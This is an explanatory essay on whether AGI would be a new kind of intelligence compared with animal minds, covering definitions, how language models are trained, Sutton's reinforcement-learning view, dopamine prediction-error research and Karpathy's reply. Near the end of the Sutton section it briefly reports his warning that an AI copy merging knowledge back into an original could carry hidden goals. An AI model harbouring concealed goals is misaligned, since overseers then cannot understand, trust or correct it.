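# Would artificial general intelligence be a new kind of intelligence compared with animal minds?

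## What is being asked, and what counts as a new kind of intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do, or learn to do, about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a person can. Until recently the only known minds belonged to animals, and those vary a great deal. Bats hunt by echo, migratory birds find their way across continents, and people prove theorems. Some researchers and philosophers think AGI would extend the range of minds that evolution has produced. Others think it would differ in kind from every animal mind, including the human one.

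Chatbots made the question pressing. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski likened its release to a talking space alien suddenly appearing. He then asked, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes him, "if it's not human intelligence, what is the nature of their intelligence?" His question compares machines only with humans, not with other animals. It also doesn't specify what would make an intelligence new, and people who try to answer it often have quite different criteria in mind.

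### Cognition, general intelligence and AGI

Cognition means the processes, such as learning, memory and decision-making, that make behaviour flexible and adaptive. A jay needs a good deal of cognition to return to food it hid last week, while a knee-jerk reflex needs none. The definition does not require neurons, so it can cover machines without prejudging how they work.

How general an intelligence is depends on how widely its cognition applies. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive, separates domain-general flexibility from specialised abilities such as a bat's echolocation. Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. People also learn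 algebra and driving within a lifetime, although natural selection never prepared them for either. But human generality has limits. People learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively a much easier problem.

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He applied it to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in essentially any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess.

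Since then, people have defined AGI by different standards. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, list ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and propose scoring machines on each against a representative sample of adults. They consider what a system can do and deliberately leave out how it does it. A machine could therefore fully meet such a definition even if it worked differently from every animal.

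The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems need different abilities and those abilities can interfere with each other, as in young children, who learn fast but plan badly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. A later section discusses this objection along with the question of whether intelligence has one scale or many dimensions. Until then, "general" means only about as broad as human intelligence.

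### How a large language model works

Most of the evidence about AGI comes from large language models. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers begin with random weights and feed the network an enormous quantity of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every point in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. An automatic procedure then shifts all the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The engineers repeat this over trillions of tokens. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the outcome as representations of statistical regularities in language. A representation here is an internal state that carries information the system uses. Prediction can teach a network so much partly because some information about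 chemistry helps it predict the next line of a chemistry textbook.

A network trained only in this way continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs. Developers therefore train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. The model produces many attempts at a task, and a person, another model or a checking program scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its weights reflect what earned reward as well as what people wrote, so describing it only as predicting the next word leaves out part of its training.

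Developers normally don't change a model's weights after training. The model responds to the conversation so far without altering its weights. Its apparent memory between sessions is usually saved text that software adds to its input. Animals don't have separate periods for learning and acting.

A model can also work as an agent, using software that lets it run programs, read the results, write files and decide what to try next without a person involved at every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's model Claude took 11 days to translate the theorem's proof into a form that a computer can check line by line. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

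### AI in December 2026

AI systems have changed quickly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, reports that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. People had failed to solve these problems, so the low success rate is weaker evidence against the AI's ability than it seems.

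Later that month, an OpenAI algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method of solving it must take time of at least 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows like *n* log log *n* divided by the square root of log *n*. That exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* increases, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c* above zero.

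Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), in the same week. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) lists Claude as the author when citing the paper. The advance is theoretical. According to the calculations in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than any computer could store.

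A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. P versus NP, roughly the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, was still open on December 3. That day, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

Researchers disagree about whether systems like these already amount to AGI, and a future AGI might not be a language model. Facts about today's models are the best available evidence, but some of them could be out of date after one more training run.

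### Four meanings of "new"

An intelligence can be new in origin. Every animal mind comes from natural selection and a period of growth, whereas a language model comes from training on text that people wrote. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, told Erika Johnson, a writer for the university, that models "learned about the world through processes unlike human learning". But a pocket calculator is also new in this sense, so anyone who wants to draw a bigger conclusion from the origin of AGI has to show that the origin affects something else.

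Inner workings are a separate matter, because different histories can lead to similar machinery. Burnell and colleagues expect that researchers will find cognitive processes in artificial systems that humans do not possess. If they are right, AGI would be new in its inner workings. (This is a forecast, made in passing, and they offer no example.)

Tests reveal a system's pattern of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues divided cognition into ten parts worth ten points each and scored GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven for reasoning on the spot, four for working memory, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. The zero is what one would expect from a network whose weights stay fixed during use. A honeybee has some of this ability, since it can learn the way to a patch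 of flowers and return the next day. GPT-5's profile is very odd by the standards of healthy animals, but a little less odd compared with certain patients. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that damages memory. Later thinkers have called such mixtures of strength and failure "strange intelligence", an idea that belongs to the case for novelty.

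An intelligence might also be new in how it exists: how many bodies it has, if any, and whether it can stop, restart or run in several places at once. No animal can split a task among copies of itself that all start with the same knowledge. Anthropic describes a research version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had proved it. After 650 ideas had failed, a staff member told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which were other instances of Claude working on parts of the problem.

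The four meanings are independent. A perfect computer simulation of a mouse's brain would be new in its origin and in its way of existing, since engineers could copy it or switch it off and on again. But it would have a mouse's abilities and, at the level of what each simulated neuron does, a mouse's inner workings. Two people could agree on every fact about the simulation and still disagree about whether it is a new kind of intelligence, because they mean different things by "new".

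### Which animals?

The word "animal" is as ambiguous as "new", because it often excludes people in ordinary speech but includes them in biology. So there are two comparisons to make, one with non-human animals alone and one with all animals, including humans.

Whether an AGI's pattern of abilities is new depends on whether we compare it with all animals or only non-human ones. Arbital defines AGI by the same broad applicability that separates humans from chimpanzees, so a machine that fit the definition exactly would be new compared with non-human animals. Its breadth would not be new compared with humans, because billions of people already have it. Similarly, the theorem-proving of October 2026 is new compared with what chimpanzees do, but humans such as Impagliazzo and Paturi had already spent years working on 3-SAT.

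Other answers are the same whether or not the comparison includes humans. A mind that people can copy, for example, is new either way. Anything new among all animals is also new among non-human animals, but a trait that is new among non-human animals may already exist in humans, so a comparison with all animals is the stricter test.

Researchers often compare machines only with people. This can't show that a machine's intelligence is new compared with animal minds, because a trait that looks alien next to a human may be ordinary in another species. An octopus, for example, can control its eight arms independently. An intelligence with many semi-independent parts seems less unusual compared with an octopus, though an octopus's arms still belong to one animal with one life.

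### Degree and kind

The contrast between degree and kind is older than computing. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, however great, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". He argued that other animals also have the faculties people prided themselves on, such as memory, attention, curiosity and reason, sometimes in rudimentary form and sometimes well developed.

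Two minds differ in degree when one has more of something they share, as when one person can hold five digits in mind and another eight. They differ in kind when no such increase or decrease could close the gap. A huge difference can still be one of degree, as Darwin argued about humans and apes.

Darwin's case rested on common descent and on direct comparison, and anyone extending his conclusion to AGI can use only the comparison. If humans and apes inherited their minds from the same ancestors through small modifications, one should expect intermediate stages and shared faculties. AGI would have no place in that family tree. People would build it and, if it resembled present models, train it on human writing, but that is a looser connection than biological inheritance. Comparison faculty by faculty can be done with a machine as well as with a dog.

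The answer may therefore depend on what "new" means. AGI would clearly differ in kind from animal minds in its origin, because it would be engineered, and no amount of natural selection amounts to engineering. Its abilities could easily differ only in degree, with the machine better at algebra and worse at remembering particular past events. And if Gopnik is right that general intelligence does not exist, there is no single quantity that one mind could have more of than another, and we would have to compare them one ability at a time.

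### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a February 2026 *Nature* comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models are AGI. If they are right, the comparison between AGI and animal minds is no longer hypothetical. The four academics, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, informally define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for breadth, or ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, or strong performance within each domain. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary and work from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite their superhuman arithmetic.

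Much of their argument consists in removing requirements. As Johnson reports, they say that general intelligence does not demand perfection or mastery of every task, since no human has either, and that it need not follow the human design or surpass human ability. They then sort the evidence into tiers:

- The Turing-test tier calls for basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study of March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
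- The expert tier calls for gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier calls for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had reached the expert tier, which is more than anyone requires of another person before crediting them with general intelligence. Eight months later, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a 27-year-old hypothesis that much of complexity theory had relied on. That result is at least a candidate for the superhuman tier, so the evidence about performance has grown stronger since Chen and colleagues wrote.

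Chen and colleagues conclude, as quoted in Daily Nous, that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". If humans were alone until now, then no chimpanzee, crow or octopus has ever had general intelligence. On this view, AGI is a new kind of intelligence compared with non-human animals but the same kind as humans, at least in its pattern of abilities. Chen and colleagues allow for much that is new in its origin and inner workings, and they call the machines both more alien and more human than anyone had imagined.

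Some of Chen and colleagues' replies to critics rely on this distinction between what a mind can do and how it came to do it. Critics point out that children learn concepts from a few examples while models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a single year. This seems right about ability, but it is a weaker point about kinds of mind, because such a large difference in the data needed is some evidence of a different way of learning. Critics also object that models do not set their own goals. Chen and colleagues answer that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent if it gave accurate answers whenever asked, even if it never started anything.

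The article's method drew the sharpest objections. Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people intelligent from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the same behaviour can come from different processes. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, then sorted pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people. They also cite a comparison in which humans and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models tended to answer with confidence.

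That comparison is decent evidence of a difference in how the models judged. The difference also shows up in behaviour, so a careful behavioural test could detect it. Their treatment of mathematics has held up less well. They attributed AI solutions of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős to rapid search and recombination of known techniques. They also noted that some of those problems were merely obscure, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis is well known.

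In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to how Chen and colleagues compare the human mind with language models, which is to treat both as black boxes and judge them by their outputs. Vannacci calls this symmetry fictitious because only one of the boxes was designed. Human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which people got the concept of intelligence, and nobody fully understands how it works. Engineers built language models and know the principle on which they operate, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci argues that this principle is enough to explain what the models do, so the explanation doesn't need to include understanding or intelligence.

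The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related point in the comments at Daily Nous. A gigantic table listing a suitable reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would think the table intelligent. So intelligence cannot consist in behaviour alone, and an inference from behaviour should use everything else that is known, including where the thing came from. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise fruit by sight, but its appearance is weaker evidence once the shopper knows that someone has been making convincing fakes.

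Maudlin's version seems easier to defend, because it treats origin as evidence that further evidence could outweigh. Vannacci needs the stronger premise that knowing how engineers trained a model amounts to knowing why it gives its answers. Johnson quotes Bergen denying this: "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged." Biologists know in outline how natural selection produced the brain, and they do not take this as a reason to leave intelligence out of explanations of human behaviour.

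Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but requires evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone". On a strict reading, no machine could pass this test, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. Humans would also fail once neuroscientists had fully explained how the brain produces behaviour. The test is fair on a looser reading, where "mechanism" means only the training objective. Researchers could then show that a network passes by examining its internal workings and finding that it reaches its answers through something that deserves to be called reasoning.

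## The view that AGI would extend the intelligence of animals

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagreed about what AI researchers should be trying to reproduce. Patel wanted to know what lets humans go to the moon and make semiconductors, which no other animal does. Sutton thought this was the wrong focus, because humans are animals first. He said of understanding human intelligence, "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there", and called language a small veneer on the surface.

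Sutton repeated the point in a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Like Darwin, he holds that humans and other animals differ by degree, although he grants that language and culture give people big advantages. He thinks squirrels use abstractions too, and can get into a bird feeder whatever obstacles its owner puts up. This time he estimated that language makes up 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. That is more than the word "veneer" suggests, but it still leaves most of intelligence to abilities that humans may share with squirrels. An AGI with those abilities would extend a range that animals already occupy.

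### Sutton's account of intelligence

Sutton takes his definition from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton argues that without a goal, nothing a system does is better or worse than anything else, so the system behaves but isn't intelligent. The goal can be almost anything. A chess program's goal is to win, a squirrel's may be to find nuts, and animals in general seek pleasure and avoid pain.

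Animals pursue their goals within a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards. They learn partly by trial and error, repeating what brought reward. They also learn to predict which events follow others and what their own actions will lead to. They don't need a teacher for this, because what happens next shows whether the prediction was right.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed also argue that learning has to be continual. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents, so nobody can give an agent everything it needs to know in advance. A new employee, for example, has to find out what a particular client likes. Javed's example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their body parts are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by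 watching their feet.

Sutton's design for an intelligent agent has four parts. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception component identifies the agent's situation, and a model of the world predicts the consequences of actions. Both a squirrel and a machine could have all four.

This is an engineer's model of an animal, and it would not be very convincing without evidence that brains contain anything like these parts. The best evidence concerns the value function.

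### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A chess player may win because of a move made an hour earlier, and the win alone doesn't show which move it was. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, deals with this by learning from changes in a prediction. Capturing a piece raises the player's estimate of the chance of winning, and that rise rewards the capture immediately.

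The method grew out of experiments on animals. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces it to the psychology of conditioning, and especially to an effect called blocking. Leon Kamin first taught rats that one signal predicted an outcome, then presented a second signal along with it. The rats learned almost nothing about the second signal, although the outcome followed it every time, because the first signal had already made the outcome unsurprising. Psychologists concluded that animals learn from errors in their predictions, and in 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into an equation. Their model worked trial by trial, and Sutton and Barto extended it to events that unfold in time.

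Let V(s) stand for the value of a situation *s*, meaning the total reward the learner expects from then on. When the learner moves from *s* to a new situation *s′* and receives a reward *r*, the prediction error δ (delta) is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. V(s) is the old estimate, and r + γV(s′) is a new one that also uses what has just happened. The learner raises V(s) a little if δ is positive, meaning that things turned out better than expected, and lowers it if δ is negative.

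The biological evidence came from monkeys. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the formula with recordings from single neurons in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then got a drop of juice. Suppose the juice is worth 1, and set γ to 1 so that a short delay costs nothing. The formula then gives these errors:

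| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before the monkey has learned to expect it | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The light comes on after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice arrives after the light, as expected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The light produces an error of +1 because the monkey could not predict when it would come on. The monkey expected nothing in particular just before the light and juice just after it.

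The neurons behaved much as the table predicts. Early in training, most of them fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. This dip is the most informative result because nothing happened at that moment for the neurons to respond to, so the monkey's brain must have represented when the juice should come.

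Between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. A later review, *Updating dopamine reward signals*, describes a harder test in which monkeys worked through several steps with changing odds of reward. The size of the dopamine response closely followed the size of the calculated error at each step.

Schultz and colleagues also describe a simple rule in which a bee keeps doing the same thing while δ is positive and otherwise tries something new at random. A model using this rule reproduces how bees forage among flowers that give varying amounts of reward. Computers have used temporal-difference learning to play backgammon and chess at a master's level.

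The same mathematics describes a game-playing program, a monkey's neurons and, more loosely, a bee's choices. Sutton and Barto started from data on animal learning, so their algorithm should be expected to fit animal behaviour, and the match isn't a case of engineers and evolution arriving at the same solution independently. The neural recordings are stronger evidence, because the algorithm could easily have matched the behaviour while the neurons did something else. They support the claim that people can build machines that share an important mechanism with animals, but they are much weaker evidence that a machine designed without any thought of animals would end up with that mechanism.

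### Challenges to the dopamine theory

Later work has confirmed the finding and complicated it. Dudhabhate and Costa think the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors is probably among the most replicated results in neuroscience. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues added causal evidence by using light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment. The artificial burst of dopamine had the effect of a surprise, and the rats learned about a signal they would normally have ignored.

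However, many dopamine neurons do other things. When a collaborator of the computational neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw recorded from mice in a virtual maze, some of these neurons responded to what the mice saw and others to how they moved. Daw had assumed the standard theory would explain the recordings, he recalls in The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*. He and his colleagues now propose that each neuron computes a prediction error from its own narrow set of inputs. Other experiments found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and that it contributes to learning when there is no reward. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) defend the prediction-error approach but call its original form "probably too simple".

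Another difficulty is that the 1997 model predicts when juice will come by representing every moment after the light separately. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) argues that this doesn't scale, because the brain would need a ready-made set of timers for each possible signal.

The most direct recent challenge comes from Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and got 50 pairings of tone and reward a day, while the other waited 600 seconds and got six. The first group needed about 94 pairings to learn and the second about nine, so both took roughly the same total time. The first group's extra pairings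 apparently didn't help it learn any sooner. In temporal-difference models, the researcher can normally choose how much an animal learns from each experience, and the models don't predict that this amount would rise in exact proportion to the time between rewards.

Burke and colleagues prefer a theory in which animals learn by looking back when something important happens, prompted by dopamine, for what came before it. In this theory, an animal learns more from each reward when rewards are rare.

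An earlier experiment seemed to count against that theory. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained mice to expect water after a certain smell, then gave some of them extra water with no warning. These mice licked less after the smell, and their dopamine response to it shrank. Other mice, which got the same extra water after a second smell, kept licking as before after the first smell, and their dopamine response to it shrank less. A simple backward-looking measure is the same for both groups, since the first smell preceded the same share of rewards in each. The temporal-difference formula can give different results for the two groups. Unannounced water makes the wait between trials more valuable, so V(s) is higher just before the smell and the jump when the smell arrives is smaller.

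The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) interpreted the result as reaffirming temporal-difference learning. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), written by supporters of the backward-looking theory, called that interpretation premature. Mice might treat the two smells as equivalent because both come before water, which would protect what they had learned about the first smell.

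Sutton's general view could still be right even if the temporal-difference account is wrong, because engineers could also program the backward-looking rule. That result would, however, weaken the specific claim that game-playing programs and monkeys already use the same algorithm. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference account significantly or to abandon it. For now, prediction errors seem to drive much of animal learning, and one family of machines seems to learn in a roughly similar way.

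### Cognition in many kinds of structure

Machines could continue what animals do by sharing an algorithm with them, but a more permissive argument doesn't need the machinery to match. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) defend what they call the cognition thesis, that cognition can arise in many structurally different systems if their parts are arranged in the right way.

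They base this on the history of research into animal minds. Scientists first looked for cognition in primates, birds, dolphins and whales. Later they extended the search to bees and ants, which have tiny brains, and to octopuses and cuttlefish, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Recently some have applied the same vocabulary to bacteria, plants and slime moulds, which have no neurons at all. At each step, researchers dropped something that had looked essential, first a brain like ours and then any brain. It would be a little odd to stop at living cells without a further reason. (One proposed reason, that only living things have goals of their own, comes up later.)

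The cases are not equally strong. Flexible learning is much less controversial in bees than in slime moulds, and anyone who reserves the word "cognition" for animals with nervous systems can reject the slime mould case. But bees and octopuses differ enough from people to show that cognition doesn't require a human-like brain.

The thesis also doesn't specify which arrangement is needed for cognition, so it can't show that any particular computer has cognition. It allows an AGI to belong to the same broad family as bees and people and still work in largely new ways internally. Voudouris and colleagues themselves mention the idea that AI is a new class of cognitive system.

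Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive and AI researcher, thinks the members of this family share computation. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* reports a September 2025 talk in which he argued that brains are computers that turn inputs into outputs, and added, "I mean it very literally". He said most of their computation is prediction, which is also what AI systems do. He thinks life was computational from the start. To show how this could have happened, he filled a simulated world with random bytes that could run as programs in a language of eight instructions. After a few million interactions, programs that copied themselves appeared, and they grew more complex.

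The experiment demonstrates that self-copying programs can arise without a designer. But the claim that everything involved is computation does little to show that AGI would extend animal intelligence. If bacteria compute, as pocket calculators do, then two things that compute could differ in almost any way. Agüera y Arcas's point about prediction is more specific, but dopamine neurons seem to predict reward, whereas a language model is trained to predict text, and these may be very different tasks.

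Agüera y Arcas also argues for continuity of origin, which is a less common argument. He follows the biologist Lynn Margulis, who held that mergers between separate organisms were key to the evolution of complex cells. When two computers start to cooperate, he says, they become one parallel computer. He thinks this happened again when humans formed societies, because a society can do things no individual can, such as transplant an organ or fly to the moon. An AI that learned from the writing of millions of people, and then worked alongside them, could be another such merger.

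When Sutton says that intelligence is continuous from squirrels to AGI, he means how it learns and what it is for. He thinks AGI would be new in its origin and in its way of existing. He told Patel that the arrival of AI is a major transition in the history of the universe, from things that replicate to things that are designed. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who understand it can change it deliberately and quickly. He also expects digital minds to exist in ways that animals can't. Every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a machine could learn once and pass everything on to its copies. A copy might also study Indonesia and merge what it learned back into the original, though Sutton warns that it could bring hidden goals with it.

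### Patel's reply about culture

Patel answered Sutton by citing the work of Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how cultures evolve. To eat seal, someone living in the Arctic has to make the bait, find the animal, kill it and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Nobody could reason all of that out alone. People worked out the steps over many generations, and each new hunter learns them by imitating older ones, perhaps with small changes. If humans got most of their abilities this way, then Sutton's squirrel example leaves out something important.

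Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction. He also denied that imitation is a basic process of animal learning, since no one shows a baby how to move its eyes or which muscles to use to make a sound. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said this applies even in school, where a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil still has to discover how to pronounce it. Javed added that he would probably make a different sound if he copied the exact movements of Sutton's mouth and tongue.

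This is a good point about muscles, but it doesn't show that imitation is unimportant. Young songbirds learn by copying an adult's song, which tells them what the result should be, but they have to find the movements themselves. The Transmitter describes research by Jesse Goldberg and colleagues, who found that while a bird learns a song, its dopamine signals follow errors in its own performance, not rewards in the usual sense. Sutton is right that the bird finds the movements by trial and error, and Patel is right that it would not learn that song without a model to copy.

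The two men also mean different things by "small". Imitation may be a small part of what happens in one person's brain and still explain most of what people can do. One of the Sequoia interviewers pointed out that the human brain has hardly evolved in 10,000 years, and Sutton agreed that it is fundamentally the same machine. Nearly everything that people have gained in that time, from writing to rockets, must therefore have come from culture. That supports continuity in inner workings, but it also means that knowing how a squirrel learns would leave most of the human pattern of abilities unexplained. (Whether culture has made humans different in kind from other animals is a dispute of its own.)

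### Whether the argument covers language models

Even if Sutton is right about animals, his argument applies only to machines that learn as animals do, and he says language models don't. He thinks that learning from human text teaches a model what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel objected that a model does make a prediction when it predicts the next token, and is corrected when it is wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action rather than the world's response to it. He also said that accurate prediction isn't a real goal, because the model doesn't influence the text it is learning to predict.

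In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel plays down the contrast between the two kinds of learning by arguing that imitation is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model guesses one token and gets a reward that depends on how well it predicted the real one. This slightly overstates the similarity, because a model in training gets the right token whatever it guesses, while a rat that turns left in a maze finds out what was on the left but isn't told what it should have done.

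Patel's stronger argument in the same essay is that reinforcement learning works on a language model only because imitation came first. Without imitation, the model would almost never solve a problem and would have no successes to learn from. He compares objecting to this first step with telling a dairy to stop heating milk because people will drink it cold. He doesn't think human learning is exactly imitation or exactly reinforcement learning, and suggests that machine imitation may be to human cultural learning as planes are to birds.

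Sutton concedes that a model can have a goal in mathematics, that of finding a proof. But he considers this a special case, because the rules of mathematics are known in advance, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world works. On that view, the proofs of 2026 don't show that language models learn as animals do. But they do count against Javed's claim, made to Sequoia Capital, that current systems completely lack the skill of forming new abstractions and planning with them. A model without any such skill seems unlikely to have found the core of an algorithm that complexity theorists had failed to find for 27 years.

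The best case for a real difference is continual learning, and Patel largely agrees with Sutton on this point. Patel pointed out in the interview that all mammals seem to learn continually, while AI systems don't but can do mathematics that almost no animal can. A model can adapt to new information within a conversation, and Patel suspects that some extension of this ability could replace continual learning. Sutton isn't satisfied by that, because the model's weights stay the same.

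At present, AI models differ from animals in how they learn as well as how often. Developers could update the weights more often, and the company Cursor already does something like this with its coding models, using data from large numbers of users. But Javed explains that updating a whole network after every experience tends to destroy what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Animals learn from a single stream of experience without such damage.

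Sutton thinks the problem can be solved. He and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They plan to let each weight change at its own speed, so that the network keeps most of its old knowledge, and to keep adding new random units so that it can continue to form new ideas. Even these agents need not closely resemble animals, because Sutton treats animal learning as an inspiration rather than a constraint.

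His argument therefore supports continuity for an AGI built along these lines. Sutton would not call a language model fully intelligent, but the usual definitions of AGI don't depend on how a system learns. If a language model becomes the first AGI, or if Chen and colleagues are right that one already has, Sutton's premises imply that the first AGI learned in a way no animal does. That would favour the view that AGI is a new kind of intelligence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reached much the same conclusion in reply to Sutton.

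## The view that AGI would be a new kind of intelligence

Karpathy (2025), who worked at OpenAI in its early years, answered Sutton in an October blog post, *Animals vs Ghosts*. He liked Sutton's ideal of a single algorithm that learns everything from its own experience, but he doubted that animals show one is possible. He wrote that AI researchers today are summoning ghosts rather than building animals. By ghosts he meant imperfect replicas of people, distilled from what people have written. He placed them at a fundamentally different point from animals in the space of possible intelligences.

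### Karpathy's argument

A zebra foal can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. A reinforcement learner with random weights would begin by twitching its muscles at random, and a foal that started this way couldn't run so soon. Karpathy infers that evolution gave the foal's brain a powerful starting point. He thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and the rest is fine-tuning of something that already works.

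A language model also needs a good starting point. Nobody can rerun evolution, so developers train the model to imitate text instead, a step Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Animals hardly ever learn this way. One animal may watch another, but nothing forces its next action to match an example, as training forces a model's next token to match the text. The nearest case Karpathy can think of is a parent guiding a child's hand to use a spoon, and he doubts that even this trains the child's brain directly.

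Patel thought the comparison with evolution failed. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away*, recorded later that month, he pointed out that human DNA holds about three gigabytes of information, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore passes on a way of acquiring knowledge rather than finished knowledge, and each brain has to grow and learn from there, whereas a model's weights already are the brain. Karpathy agreed about the DNA but replied that a network trained to imitate text picks up facts and also develops internal procedures for learning and solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the cognitive core.

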